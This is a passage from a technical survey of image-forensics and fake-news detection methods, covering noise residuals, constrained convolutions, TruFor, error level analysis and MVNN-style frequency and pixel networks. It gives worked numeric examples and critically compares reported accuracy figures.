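| 2 | −3.5 | 2.75 | −3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient has disappeared. Residuals are about 3 on the grainy side and close to zero on the pasted side, so the seam between them is now the most obvious feature of the grid.

However, the filter does not remove all content, so outlines and texture still appear in every residual. Where a surface of brightness 100 meets one of 200, for example, a pixel on the darker side has one neighbour at 200, which gives it a residual of 25, far larger than the grain.

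This kind of evidence relies on the idea, stated in *A Noise and Edge extraction-based dual-branch method for Shallowfake and Deepfake Localization* (2024), that a genuine image has consistent noise throughout and an object from another image is unlikely to match it. Consistent noise is an idealisation, since some patches are too flat or too busy to carry a readable trace. *Forensic Similarity for Digital Images* (2019), which compares the processing traces of two patches, excludes these by their entropy, which is 0 if all pixels have the same brightness and about 5.5 if all 256 values are equally common. It accepts only patches between 1.8 and 5.2, so an overexposed sky fails whether or not anyone edited it.

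### The constrained convolution and MISLNet

Engineers can design high-pass filters by hand. The best-known set, the spatial rich model (SRM) filters, comes from the search for messages hidden in images. Bayar and Stamm let the network learn its filters instead, under a rule that keeps them from responding to plain content. For a filter with weights w, where w(0, 0) is the centre,

w(0, 0) = −1 and Σ w(i, j) = 1, summed over all other positions.

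If x is the patch of pixels under the filter, the response is

r = Σ w(i, j) · x(i, j) − x(0, 0).

The sum is a weighted average of the neighbours, although some weights may be negative, and it predicts the centre pixel. The response is the prediction error, the predicted value minus the actual one. The filter in the worked grid follows the rule with four equal weights. Training can find other weights that predict better, or whose errors better reveal that someone has processed the image. Because all the weights add up to zero, a flat area gives a response of zero at any brightness.

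The neighbours' weights must sum to 1 and the centre weight must be −1. Each training step shifts these values slightly, so the program divides the neighbours' weights by their sum and resets the centre to −1. If the sum is close to zero, the division makes the weights very large. For example, four neighbours with weights 0.5, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.35 have a sum of 0.05, and the division turns them into 10, −8, 6 and −7. The centre pixel, still weighted −1, then has little effect on the result. *Noise and Edge Based Dual Branch Image Manipulation Detection* (2022) attributes fluctuations during training to this effect and proposes a modified procedure.

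Bayar and Stamm's 2016 network, which used the constrained layer as its first layer, detected several kinds of editing with an average accuracy of 99.10%. *Universal Image Manipulation Detection using Deep Siamese Convolutional Neural Network* (2018) lists these as Gaussian blurring, median filtering, added noise and resampling, which happens when someone resizes or rotates a picture. *Constrained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bayar and Stamm, 2018) reports accuracy of up to 99.97% and says the network stayed accurate on photographs from camera models missing from the training set.

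These figures are for recognizing processing steps. As with double compression, a step applied to the whole picture, such as a platform's resizing, is not evidence of tampering.

MISLNet, the network built around this layer, is small by current standards. *Forensic Similarity for Digital Images* describes five convolutional blocks followed by two layers of 200 units each. The first block contains only the filter layer, originally with three filters of 5×5 weights. Each later block adds normalisation, a non-linear step and pooling, which shrinks the grid. The 200 numbers from the last layer represent the patch's processing history.

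The 2019 paper doubled the number of filters in the first layer to six, gave it full-colour input and dropped the constraint, which Bayar and Stamm had defined only for a single channel. It then trained the network to identify which of 50 camera models had produced each of two million image patches. The network probably did not need the constraint here because it was trained on camera labels, and the scene in a photograph gives little hint of the camera. *TrueFake* (2025) later retrained MISLNet to detect synthetic images.

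One network derived from this design has been tested on images closer to news material. *A constrained convolutional neural network with attention mechanism for image manipulation detection* reports 87% accuracy and 93% precision on MediaEval, a collection of social media images, compared with at most 84% and 90% for earlier methods. Neither figure measures the share of genuine images that the network wrongly flags.

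### Noise filters beside colour

A residual shows that two regions differ in grain, but it shows object boundaries poorly. The colour image has clear outlines and may contain visible mistakes, such as an unnatural edge or a wrong shade. Two-stream networks therefore process both and combine the results. *TruFor* (Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) credits Zhou and colleagues with pioneering this design in a 2018 network with one stream for colour and one for noise.

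Later networks differ mainly in how they extract the noise. *Constrained R-CNN* (2019) replaced the fixed SRM filters with constrained ones and found that these kept more information, including recognisable objects, which is partly a drawback because the filter is meant to suppress content. *MVSS-Net* (2021) also found constrained filters better than SRM for its noise branch. *ManTra-Net* uses SRM, constrained and ordinary filters together in its first layer. It then identifies the image's dominant features and marks whatever deviates from them, so it does not need to have been trained on the particular edit.

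### Maps of edited regions

TruFor, the network that Guillaro and colleagues built, became a standard point of comparison. It outputs a map of suspicious pixels, a second map of how far to trust the first, and one score for the whole image. It works as follows:

1. A CNN turns the picture into a noise fingerprint called Noiseprint++. Guillaro and colleagues trained it on 24,757 unedited photographs from 1,475 camera models, which they resized, compressed and brightened or darkened in up to 512 combinations. Two patches should get the same fingerprint only if they share the camera model, the position in the frame and the processing. Because position counts, a region that someone moved within one photograph can also stand out.
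2. A transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of its input directly, takes the colour picture and the fingerprint on parallel branches and produces the anomaly map.
3. A further part learns where the anomaly map tends to be wrong and produces the confidence map.
4. The program condenses both maps into eight numbers, such as the average and the maximum, with less weight on pixels of low confidence. A small network turns these into the score.

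Guillaro and colleagues tested TruFor on eight datasets that were separate from the training data. The datasets covered pasted objects, regions copied within one image, faces replaced by a GAN and objects redrawn by a diffusion model. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, TruFor's average F1 for marking the edited pixels was 0.70, compared with 0.60 for a later version of CAT-Net, which reads DCT coefficients, and 0.43 for MVSS-Net. TruFor's F1 on individual datasets ranged from 0.93 on DSO-1, a set of pasted objects, to 0.40 on NIST16, a forensic benchmark of mixed edits.

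Seven of the datasets also contained genuine photographs, which allowed a check on false alarms.

| Network | Genuine images passed | Tampered images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *MVSS-Net* | 28.5% | 88.6% |
| CAT-Net, later version | 41.6% | 88.2% |
| TruFor, using only the map's highest value | 10.9% | 96.7% |
| TruFor, full score | 90.9% | 65.6% |

The programs in the first three rows classify an image by the strongest spot on its map. Nearly every photograph has some odd spot, so they raise many false alarms. TruFor's full score avoids most of these but misses a third of the tampered images. Among 1,000 pictures, 100 of them tampered, TruFor would flag about 66 of the tampered ones and 82 genuine ones, a precision of 44%. For MVSS-Net, the precision would be 12%.

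Guillaro and colleagues advise TruFor users to discard the map when the score indicates that an image is genuine, because the map then shows only random statistical anomalies. They also report that large uniform areas can produce false marks, and that in one tampered picture such an area caused the confidence map to mark a correct detection as unreliable. TruFor cannot detect wholly synthetic images.

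Several benchmarks from 2026 show how much such results depend on the training data. For *GIFTBench*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2026) made 115,013 images with known edited regions, using pasting, copying, removal and AI editing. They retrained existing networks on these images and also built their own, ForenScope. *Impostor* (2026) presented PANet, which has one branch for the scene's structure and another for residuals. The table gives F1 scores for marking edited pixels on outside datasets.

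| Network | Training data | Columbia | CocoGlide | AutoSplice | BR-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | CASIA v2 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| TruFor | *GIFTBench* | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| ForenScope | *GIFTBench* | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| PANet | *Impostor* | not given | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.36 |

Columbia contains conventional pasting, and the other three contain AI edits. CASIA v2 is a 2013 collection of conventional edits. Changing the training set raised TruFor's result on AutoSplice from 0.32 to 0.92, a larger difference than any between the networks trained on *GIFTBench*.

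ForenScope has the best average of the networks that Dou and colleagues compared, 0.67 over nine outside datasets, but it is much worse than TruFor on Columbia. It has no noise stream and instead adapts DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, to tell real images from manipulated ones. Its high average goes against the older view that a forensic network must suppress content first, at least for AI edits, where an object may look wrong as well as have the wrong grain.

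ForenScope can also judge whole images. Its average AUC on eight outside datasets was 0.94 after training on *GIFTBench* and 0.73 after training on CASIA v2. Dou and colleagues leave genuine images out of the F1 scores for maps, so those scores don't count areas wrongly marked in real photographs.

The networks mostly missed kinds of edits that were not in their training data, and seldom marked the wrong region. A map with no marked regions is therefore weak evidence that the image is unedited.

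Nichols, Appapogu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization*, tested the case closest to fake news. They used 11 AI methods to edit everyday photographs and news photographs from USA Today, the Washington Post, the BBC and the Guardian. MMFusion, a 2024 network by Triaridis and Mezaris, was trained on the news photographs and reached a pixel-level AUC of 0.97 on other news photographs edited by methods it had seen in training. Its AUC fell to 0.92 on everyday photographs edited by those methods, 0.74 on news photographs edited by unfamiliar methods, and 0.57, little better than guessing, on everyday photographs edited by unfamiliar methods. TruFor reached only 0.59 even on familiar edits.

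Nichols and colleagues also asked people to judge how realistic the edits were. Detectors did about equally well on realistic and unconvincing edits, so a network may miss a change that readers would notice. AI editing tools often alter pixels outside the region the user selected, which blurs the boundary that a detector should map. In the test, these pixels counted at half weight.

Detectors of edited images can score much lower on collections they were not trained on. *GDD* (2026) reports that TruFor, trained on one collection of doctored satellite images, scored an F1 of 0.95 there and 0.27 on another. *From Detection to Localization* (2026) describes a single system for synthetic and tampered images whose score fell less. Its intersection over union, the overlap between the marked and true regions divided by their combined area, was 78% on its own test data and 73% on an outside collection,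 SID-Set. PANet reached 46% on SID-Set, though the two systems may not have been tested on the same images.

### Error level analysis

Error level analysis (ELA) looks for uneven compression with nothing more than an ordinary image program. Neal Krawetz, an American forensics researcher, gave it this name in 2007. The examiner saves the image I again at a known quality q, opens the result I_q, and takes the difference at every pixel:

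E(x, y) = |I(x, y) − I_q(x, y)|

Because the differences are small, the program usually brightens them for display. A region that stands out may have a different history.

Resaving a JPEG can reveal a pasted object because each save rounds the picture's frequency coefficients to multiples of a step size. Suppose that at one frequency the background was first saved with step 12, and the editor's final save used step 4. The background's coefficients are still multiples of 12. An object pasted from an uncompressed photograph went through only the final save, so its coefficients are multiples of 4. The examiner now saves the picture with step 6. The background's values 0, 12 and 24 stay the same, while the object's values 4, 8, 16 and 20 become 6, 6, 18 and 18. Each of these object values has moved by 2, so the object appears brighter than the background in an image of the differences.

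If the editor had saved with the coarser step, 12 after 4, both regions would hold multiples of 12 and the map would be dark everywhere. Saving the whole picture repeatedly has a similar effect, because each save changes it less than the one before.

The main objection is that an ELA map can be bright where nothing was edited. If an examiner runs ELA at quality 50 on an uncompressed, unedited picture containing the rows of sky and grass from the earlier examples, the sky row changes by an average of 0.25 brightness levels per pixel. The grass row, 90, 160, 70, 150, 85, 170, 60, 140, comes back as 89, 164, 67, 154, 84, 167, 66, 137, an average change of 3.1. The grass is therefore about twelve times as bright in the map as the sky. Sharp outlines and lettering also appear bright, and viewers expect to find forgeries there.

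In May 2013, Krawetz used error level analysis (ELA) to argue that the 2012 World Press Photo of the Year was a composite. Two independent experts examined the photographer's files for the organisers and confirmed the picture's integrity. One of them, Hany Farid, said that ELA mislabels altered and original images with equal likelihood. Krawetz replied that it is "up to the user to interpret the results". On that view, a single mistaken reading doesn't discredit the method, but an ELA map alone can't establish whether a picture was altered.

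A CNN can take over the interpretation of error level analysis (ELA) maps. *Detection of Tool based Edited Images from Error Level Analysis* (2022) trains one on ELA versions of images from the CASIA collection. *Forged Image Detection using SOTA Image Classification Deep Learning Methods* (Joshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives ELA versions of CASIA v2 images to five large networks already trained to classify ordinary pictures. A network could in principle learn that grass is always bright in such maps.

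CASIA v2 is a poor test of whether a network can detect editing from error level analysis (ELA). *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis* (Mandala, 2026) reports that 60% of the dataset's tampered images are TIFF files, which normally avoid JPEG's losses, while none of its genuine images are. Checking only whether a file is a TIFF gives an AUC of 0.80, and adding file size and dimensions raises it to 0.92. ELA responds strongly to whether an image was previously saved as a JPEG, so a network trained on the whole dataset may learn to recognize the file format instead of the editing.

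Mandala offers the best statistical defence of ELA, using a conventional classifier instead of a CNN. On only the JPEG files in CASIA v2, ELA at quality 75 alone gave an AUC of 0.81. Combining seven qualities from 30 to 95 gave 0.99, because some of them are informative whatever the original setting was. The full system still had an AUC of 0.98 when related images were grouped so that none appeared in both training and test data.

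The gain did not carry over well to other data. The AUC was 0.71 on pasted image blocks from Columbia. It was 0.50, or chance level, on CoMoFoD images, where the copied region came from the same photograph and so had the same history as its surroundings. When Mandala first resaved all of CASIA v2, the AUC was 0.95 at quality 95 and 0.84 at quality 85. Mandala recommends the method for screening large collections, but says other evidence is needed before anyone calls a picture forged.

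At least one detector of false posts uses ELA. *Emulating Reader Behaviors for Fake News Detection* (2023) passes each news image and its ELA version through ResNet50, a widely used CNN, then joins the two results and combines them with the text. Including the original image may help the network allow for texture. But at least one platform has usually compressed the images in posts, and ELA is least informative after such compression.

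### Images that nobody altered

All these networks should give a low score to the crash photograph with the false MH370 caption, and TruFor, which passed 91% of genuine images in its test, probably would. Neither its map nor an ELA map would be blank, though, and a reader who expects a forgery could easily mistake a bright patch on the wreckage for a sign of editing.

The remaining 9% are a different problem, because a flag on an unaltered photograph may send a fact-checker looking for an original version that does not exist. It would be more useful to find out where and when someone took the picture. Raj and Meel (2021), in *A Review of Web Infodemic Analysis and Detection Trends across Multi-modalities*, found that researchers had built separate modules for tampered and misleading images, and that no single system handled every kind of fake-news image.

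## Networks that combine frequency and pixel features to classify news posts

An unaltered photograph with a false caption has no editing traces, so a detector of false posts needs other evidence. Qi and colleagues expected to find it in the degradation that repeated saving causes in an image file and in the striking content that people who write false posts prefer. Their Multi-domain Visual Neural Network (MVNN) uses one branch on the image's frequency data for the first kind of evidence and another on its pixels for the second, then combines them into a probability that the post is fake news. Later models added the post's text and kept, changed or dropped the frequency branch. Tests of these models give a rough idea of how much the frequency branch helps.

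### Earlier image features

Early rumour detectors described a post's images with simple statistics, such as their number, type and popularity. Other researchers measured forensic traces, such as breaks in the grid of 8×8 blocks that JPEG compression leaves. In 2015 and 2016, the organisers of Verifying Multimedia Use, a task in the MediaEval series of research competitions, gave participants seven types of forensic features. Later researchers derived more forensic features and combined them with information about the post and its author. These features target particular kinds of editing, so they reveal little about a misleading image that is unedited.

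Researchers then used VGG-19, a 19-layer CNN trained to classify the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used the 4,096 outputs of one of its last layers to describe the image and combined them with the text. Qi and colleagues object that this description is too general. VGG-19 can recognise a fire or a crowd, but it wasn't trained to detect what the images in false posts have in common.

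### The frequency branch

MVNN turns an image into frequency features in six steps:

1. It computes the DCT coefficients of every 8×8 block.
2. For each of the 64 frequencies, it counts how often each coefficient value occurs across all blocks. This gives 64 histograms.
3. It applies a Fourier transform to each histogram.
4. It samples each result down to 250 values, so every image yields 64 × 250 = 16,000 numbers, whatever its size.
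5. One small CNN processes each of the 64 rows with the same filters. It has three blocks, each with a convolution and a pooling step, followed by an ordinary layer that condenses the row.
6. It joins the 64 condensed rows end to end and reduces them to one vector of 64 numbers.

The Fourier transform in the third step describes a row of numbers by the strength of the waves it contains, much as the DCT does. Here the row is a histogram rather than a row of pixels, so a strong wave means that the histogram has a repeating pattern of the kind that double compression produces.

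In the earlier example, a save with step 3 alone gave a count of 3 in each of ten neighbouring bins. A save with step 5 followed by one with step 3 gave counts of 5, 0, 5, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 5, 0. Position *k* in the table below is the strength of the wave that repeats *k* times across the ten bins.

| Saves | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 only | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
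| Step 5, then step 3 | 30 | 0 | 6.2 | 0 | 16.2 | 0 |

Position 0 holds the total count, which is the same in both rows. The twice-saved image has two more peaks, which stay in place if the whole pattern shifts by a bin or two. In a real photograph, the slope of the histogram also produces large values near position 0, but the compression peaks can lie well away from it.

Forensic networks often use only the lowest frequencies. Qi and colleagues found that all 64 frequencies helped in this task, and that joining the rows end to end worked better than the other ways they tried to combine them. Their branch does not take the quantisation table as input, which is probably a weakness, because the most accurate histogram network in tests by Kwon and colleagues was the one that did.

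### The pixel branch

The other branch is a CNN with four blocks. Each block applies 3×3 filters, then 1×1 filters, then a pooling step that shrinks the grid. A 1×1 filter combines the responses of different filters at a single position, which condenses them with little computation.

A standard CNN classifies an image using only the output of the network's last block. Qi and colleagues also wanted the colours and lines from the early blocks, since earlier research had linked an image's emotional effect to features at every level. They therefore condense an output from each of the four blocks into a vector. The resulting vectors, v₁ to v₄, represent features that range roughly from lines and colours through textures to whole objects.

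Textures consist of lines, and objects consist of textures, so the four vectors depend on each other. To model this, MVNN passes them through a gated recurrent unit (GRU). A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory, called the hidden state h. Most sequences for such networks are sentences or sound recordings. Here the sequence is the depth of the CNN. At each step t the GRU computes

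rₜ = σ(W_r[vₜ, hₜ₋₁] + b_r)

zₜ = σ(W_z[vₜ, hₜ₋₁] + b_z)

h̃ₜ = tanh(W_h[vₜ, rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁] + b_h)

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

The network learns the matrices W and the offsets b during training. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it to the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The reset gate r sets how much of the old memory goes into the proposed new memory h̃, and the update gate z sets how much of the old memory the proposal replaces. For example, if an entry of the old memory is 0.2, its proposed value is 0.8 and z is 0.75, the new entry is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65.

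MVNN uses a bidirectional GRU, which processes the sequence from v₁ to v₄ and from v₄ to v₁. Each pass produces 32 numbers per level, so the output is four vectors of 64 numbers, each the same length as the vector from the frequency branch.

### Weighing the two branches

MVNN now has five vectors: l₀ from the frequency branch and l₁ to l₄ from the pixel branch. A worn but ordinary-looking image calls for more weight on l₀, and a clean file with a lurid scene calls for more on the others. The network sets these weights separately for every image with an attention mechanism:

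sᵢ = vᵀ tanh(W lᵢ + b)

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

u = Σᵢ αᵢ lᵢ

Here v is a learned vector, unrelated to v₁ to v₄. Each lᵢ gets a score sᵢ. The exponential makes all scores positive, and the division makes the weights αᵢ add up to 1. The table shows invented scores for one image, along with the first entry of each vector.

| Vector | Score | Exponential | Weight | First entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
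| l₀, frequency | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.336 | 0.8 |
| l₁, lines and colours | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.137 | −0.2 |
| l₂, textures | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.112 | 0.1 |
| l₃, parts of objects | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.167 | 0.4 |
| l₄, objects | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.249 | 0.6 |

The first entry of u is the weighted sum, about 0.47. A plain average would give 0.34, so attention has moved the result closer to the frequency vector. With equal scores, the frequency branch would have a weight of only one fifth, because the pixel branch supplies four of the five vectors.

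The final layer turns u into two probabilities, one for fake news and one for real news. Qi and colleagues first trained the two branches separately, then fine-tuned the whole network.

### Results on Weibo

The dataset contained 9,528 posts from the Chinese microblogging platform Weibo, each with one image. About half the posts were false. Qi and colleagues sorted the posts into 200 groups by topic and kept each group entirely in the training, validation or test set. Otherwise, a network could score well by recognising events from its training data.

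The baselines for MVNN were logistic regression on forensic features, VGG-19, and an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. The comparison also included each of MVNN's two branches on its own. All the networks received only the image as input.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic features | 65.0% | 61.2% | 57.9% |
| VGG-19, as trained on ImageNet | 72.1% | 66.9% | 73.8% |
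| Autoencoder | 73.4% | 68.5% | 74.4% |
| MVNN, frequency branch alone | 73.7% | 69.8% | 71.7% |
| VGG-19, trained further on Weibo | 75.4% | 74.0% | 68.9% |
| MVNN, pixel branch alone | 79.4% | 79.2% | 72.8% |
| MVNN | 84.6% | 80.9% | 85.7% |

These figures imply that about 45% of the test images came from false posts. A program that labelled every image real would therefore be right about 55% of the time, and the forensic features were only ten points better. The frequency branch beat the forensic features by almost nine points and came close to VGG-19 without any information about what the image shows.

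The last two rows show that the frequency branch mainly helps the network catch images from false posts. The pixel branch alone missed 27% of them, and the full network missed 14%. I estimate from the published precision that the share of real-news images wrongly flagged hardly changed, at around 15% to 16%.

The other parts of the design matter less. Accuracy fell to 82.7% when Qi and colleagues replaced attention with simple joining, to 82.8% when they removed the GRU, and to 80.3% when they removed both the GRU and the outputs from the earlier blocks. The first two drops, of 1.9 and 1.8 points, are each about 35 of some 1,900 test images, so chance may account for part of them.

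They then combined the image features with the post's text, using three existing methods. attRNN uses attention to connect the text with parts of the image. EANN trains a second network to predict which event a post is about, and adjusts the features to make that prediction fail, so that they carry over to new events. MVAE compresses the text and image into one shared code and learns to rebuild both from it.

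| Image features | attRNN | EANN | MVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic features | 73.5% | 78.0% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19, trained further on Weibo | 84.9% | 84.1% | 83.2% |
| MVNN | 90.1% | 89.7% | 89.1% |

Accuracy with MVNN's features was 89.1% to 90.1%, which was 5.2 to 5.9 points higher than with VGG-19's. The choice of image features affected accuracy more than the method of joining them to the text.

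### Are the explanations right?

The results show that images from false and real Weibo posts differ in both the frequency and pixel domains, but not why they differ. Qi and colleagues offer an explanation for each branch of the network, but the evidence for both explanations is weaker than the accuracy figures.

To illustrate how repeated uploads degrade images, they show two enlarged faces, a blocky one from a false post and a clean one from a real post. Repeated uploads are a plausible explanation for the frequency branch's accuracy, but the branch would be just as accurate if the two groups of images differed in some other way that affects DCT histograms, such as their original resolution, the software that saved them, or the amount of text in them. Researchers could test these possibilities by comparing images with a known number of uploads.

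Repeated uploading also does not always strengthen the trace. Saving a picture twice with identical quantisation tables leaves almost no trace, so a picture that circulates on a single platform with fixed settings may change little after the first upload. Traces build up when the settings change between saves, or when someone crops or resizes the picture.

Qi and colleagues point out a related problem. They plotted the features of the test images with t-SNE, which arranges long vectors on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together. In the plot for the frequency branch, fake-news and real-news images overlapped heavily. Compression is supposed to mark fake-news images, but they explain that platforms compress every uploaded image, which partly covers the older traces and makes the two groups more alike.

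In Qi and colleagues' case studies, the pixel branch did not flag two false posts, one about a lost child and one claiming that juice drinks give children leukaemia, but the frequency branch and the full network labelled both correctly. Qi and colleagues plot the variance of the DCT coefficients at each of the 64 frequencies and say that a larger variance generally means heavier recompression. On this basis, they conclude that the two pictures are probably old.

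That rule does not hold in general. Take seven coefficients at one frequency: −13, −5, −2, 0, 2, 5 and 13. Their variance is about 57. Saving with step 8 turns them into −16, −8, 0, 0, 0, 8 and 16, which raises the variance to about 91. Saving with step 30 turns them all into 0, so the variance is 0. The scene affects the variance far more than either save does. Even before compression, the finest wave was far stronger in the earlier block of grass than in the block of sky, so a large variance may only mean that the picture is full of detail.

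This is a bigger problem for the interpretation of the two cases than for the network. The network's input is the transformed histograms, not their variance, and the histograms contain the repeating patterns that do indicate recompression.

For the pixel branch, Qi and colleagues show pairs of images of fires, earthquakes and collapsed roads in which the fake-news image is more dramatic. People who write false posts have a motive to choose such pictures, since posts with images get 11 times as many reposts as posts without, by one estimate the paper cites. But the network has no measure of emotion, and its training labels only mark whether a post was false. The grouping by topic makes it less likely that the branch simply memorised events, but it could still have learned which subjects or styles of picture are common in rumours.

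The two pictures that only the pixel branch detected fit the explanation reasonably well. One showed the South Korean president Lee Myung-bak kneeling in prayer, but the post claimed he was apologising to the nation for the sexual assault of a seven-year-old girl. The other showed a model of a giant snake, which the post presented as real. As with the crash photograph, MVNN would give the same score to an honest report of the prayer that used the same picture.

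### Later networks with DCT histograms

*MVFNN* (Xue, Wang and Xu, 2020) adds features from a tamper detector to pixel-domain and frequency-domain features, and a final module combines all three with physical features of the picture. The paper reports a gain of at least 4.29% over existing methods, but that figure is for the whole network and doesn't show how much the frequency input contributes.

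In *Multimodal Fusion with Co-Attention Networks for Fake News Detection*, Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2021) reuse MVNN's 64 rows of 250 values unchanged. They stack the rows into one grid and slide filters along each row without mixing frequencies, then apply parallel filters of different sizes. VGG-19 processes the pixels, and BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors, processes the words.

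Their model, MCAN, joins these three sources by co-attention. In ordinary attention a network compares parts of one input with each other. In co-attention the questions come from one source and the answers from another:

A(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

If the queries Q come from the text and the keys K and values V come from the image, QKᵀ measures how well each part of the image matches the text. Dividing by √d keeps these scores in a manageable range, and the softmax, the same exponential-and-divide step as in MVNN's attention, turns them into weights on V. MCAN has four such layers. The first joins the pixel and frequency features, the second brings in the frequency features again, and the last two bring in the text. Wu and colleagues based this order on the way people look at a picture, read the text and look again.

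| Input to MCAN | Weibo | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency features only | 71.7% | 66.5% |
| Pixels only | 85.7% | 67.1% |
| Text only | 87.6% | 63.3% |
| All three, simply joined | 86.9% | 73.7% |
| All three, with co-attention | 89.9% | 80.9% |

The frequency figure for Weibo is close to the 73.7% that MVNN's branch reached. On Weibo, text alone did better than all three sources simply joined together, so an extra input can hurt results if the network combines it badly. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they removed the frequency features, but they show the loss only in a bar chart. They report that removing parts hurt much less on Weibo than on Twitter. The Twitter set has only 512 different images, which makes its results less reliable.

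Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a similar frequency network in *Fake News Detection Based on Cross-Modal Ambiguity Computation and Multi-Scale Feature Fusion*. They call it a DCT network, although their formula applies a Fourier transform to the image. Co-attention again combines it with VGG-19 and BERT. They also check for mismatches between picture and text. A program writes a caption for the image, BERT turns the caption and the post into vectors, and the angle between the vectors measures how well they agree. The complete model reached an F1 of 94.0% on Weibo.

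This kind of check assumes that the pictures in false posts match the text poorly. Li and Sun (2026), in *Multimodal rumor detection enhanced by external evidence and forgery features*, cite a large analysis that disputes this, because people who spread rumours often choose pictures that closely match the text.

### Fourier transforms of features and of whole images

In other models, "frequency" means something quite different. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency Spectrum is More Effective for Multimodal Representation and Fusion*, apply the Fourier transform to learned features rather than to the picture itself. They resize the picture to 224×224 pixels, cut it into patches, and use a CNN to compute a list of learned feature values for each patch. They then apply one Fourier transform along the sequence of patches and another along the sequence of words in the text.

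Suppose one learned feature responds to water. If four patches in a row all show water, the feature's values are 1, 1, 1, 1 and the transform is 4, 0, 0, 0. If only every other patch shows water, the values are 1, 0, 1, 0 and the transform is 2, 0, 2, 0. High frequencies here mean that the content changes quickly from patch to patch. They are unrelated to JPEG steps or the finest detail in the pixels, and resizing the picture has already disturbed most of the compression traces.

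After the transform, the model squares the strength of each wave, which discards the wave's position, and multiplies the result by learned filters. Lao and colleagues call this spectrum compression. In the next step, called co-selection, the model uses a summary of the text's spectrum to strengthen or weaken parts of the image's spectrum, and a summary of the image's spectrum to do the same to the text's. An inverse transform then turns both back into ordinary features. Because each value in the spectrum depends on every patch, the model can relate distant parts of a picture without comparing every pair of patches, which saves time.

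The complete model reached 90.1% accuracy on Weibo. Accuracy fell to 86.6% without spectrum compression and to 88.3% without co-selection. Both reduced versions still contain the Fourier transform, so these drops do not measure the value of working with frequencies. Accuracy is also sensitive to the number of filters in the compression step. It was 83.9% with one filter, which is lower than with no compression, and 90.1% with two.

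Su, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Analysis and Adaptive Discriminator for Fake News Detection*, used this approach for one of four "discriminators", modules that each target one kind of deceit. The frequency discriminator, intended to find manipulated images, applies a Fourier transform to VGG-19's image features and uses the text to suppress parts of the result. The other three look for emotional exaggeration, faulty logic, and mismatches between picture and text. A routing mechanism sets how strongly each contributes for a given post.

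Removing the frequency discriminator lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 90.6% on Weibo and from 89.4% to 88.6% on GossipCop, a collection of English-language celebrity news. Removing the module for logic lowered accuracy on Weibo by 1.7 points. Removing the module for exaggeration lowered it by 1.0 point, even though that module only sets negative values to zero and has no weights to learn. Su and colleagues used 1,996 test posts from Weibo, so the 1.8-point drop from removing the frequency discriminator corresponds to about 36 posts.

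This module probably doesn't detect manipulation in the forensic sense, because VGG-19's later layers have already lost much of the faint detail that editing leaves, and a Fourier transform can't restore it.

Li and Sun went back to the image itself. They argue that the DCT mainly captures block-by-block traces of one compression method, while a Fourier transform of the whole image may show other kinds of manipulation as well. For each colour channel, with pixel values X(m, n) and an image of H by W pixels, they compute

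F(u, v) = Σₘ Σₙ X(m, n) · e^(−2πi(um/H + vn/W))

and keep ln(1 + |F(u, v)|). The absolute value gives the strength of each wave, and the logarithm reduces the enormous range of these strengths. They then set a disc in the centre of the spectrum to zero. The disc holds the lowest frequencies, which describe the broad layout of the scene, so the effect resembles that of the high-pass filters in forensic networks. A CNN with filters of several sizes, followed by attention, condenses the rest into a "forgery feature".

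The model also uses text from BERT, pixels from a CNN, and up to five texts and five images that a web search found for the post. Li and Sun tested it on MR2, a dataset of Weibo and Twitter posts in three classes: rumour, non-rumour and unverified. They measured mean class accuracy, the share of each class that the model labelled correctly, averaged over the three classes. Removing the forgery feature lowered this from 94.9% to 92.2% on Weibo and from 94.1% to 91.1% on Twitter. Removing the web evidence instead lowered it by 3.0 points on Weibo and 2.3 on Twitter.

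Almost all of the change is in the rumour class. The forgery feature raised the share of rumours the model caught from 85.9% to 96.1% on Weibo and from 77.5% to 91.5% on Twitter. On Twitter, however, precision for rumours fell from 93.5% to 85.5%, so part of the gain in mean class accuracy comes from labelling more posts as rumours. MVNN's frequency branch also raised the share of false posts caught, but without a visible drop in precision.

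Li and Sun conclude that capturing traces of tampering is crucial for detecting rumours. Their labels show whether a post was a rumour, not whether its image was edited, so the feature could equally reflect recompression or the kind of picture used in rumours.

### What the frequency input is worth

The next table lists the losses that the researchers measured on Weibo posts. Only the model in the first row does not use text, and the last row uses mean class accuracy on a different set of posts.

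| Model | Frequency input | Part removed | Complete | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | DCT histograms of the image | Frequency branch | 84.6% | 79.4% |
| Lao and colleagues | Fourier transform of learned features | Spectrum compression | 90.1% | 86.6% |
| Lao and colleagues | Fourier transform of learned features | Co-selection | 90.1% | 88.3% |
| Su and colleagues | Fourier transform of VGG-19 and text features | Frequency discriminator | 92.4% | 90.6% |
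| Li and Sun | Fourier transform of the image | Forgery feature | 94.9% | 92.2% |

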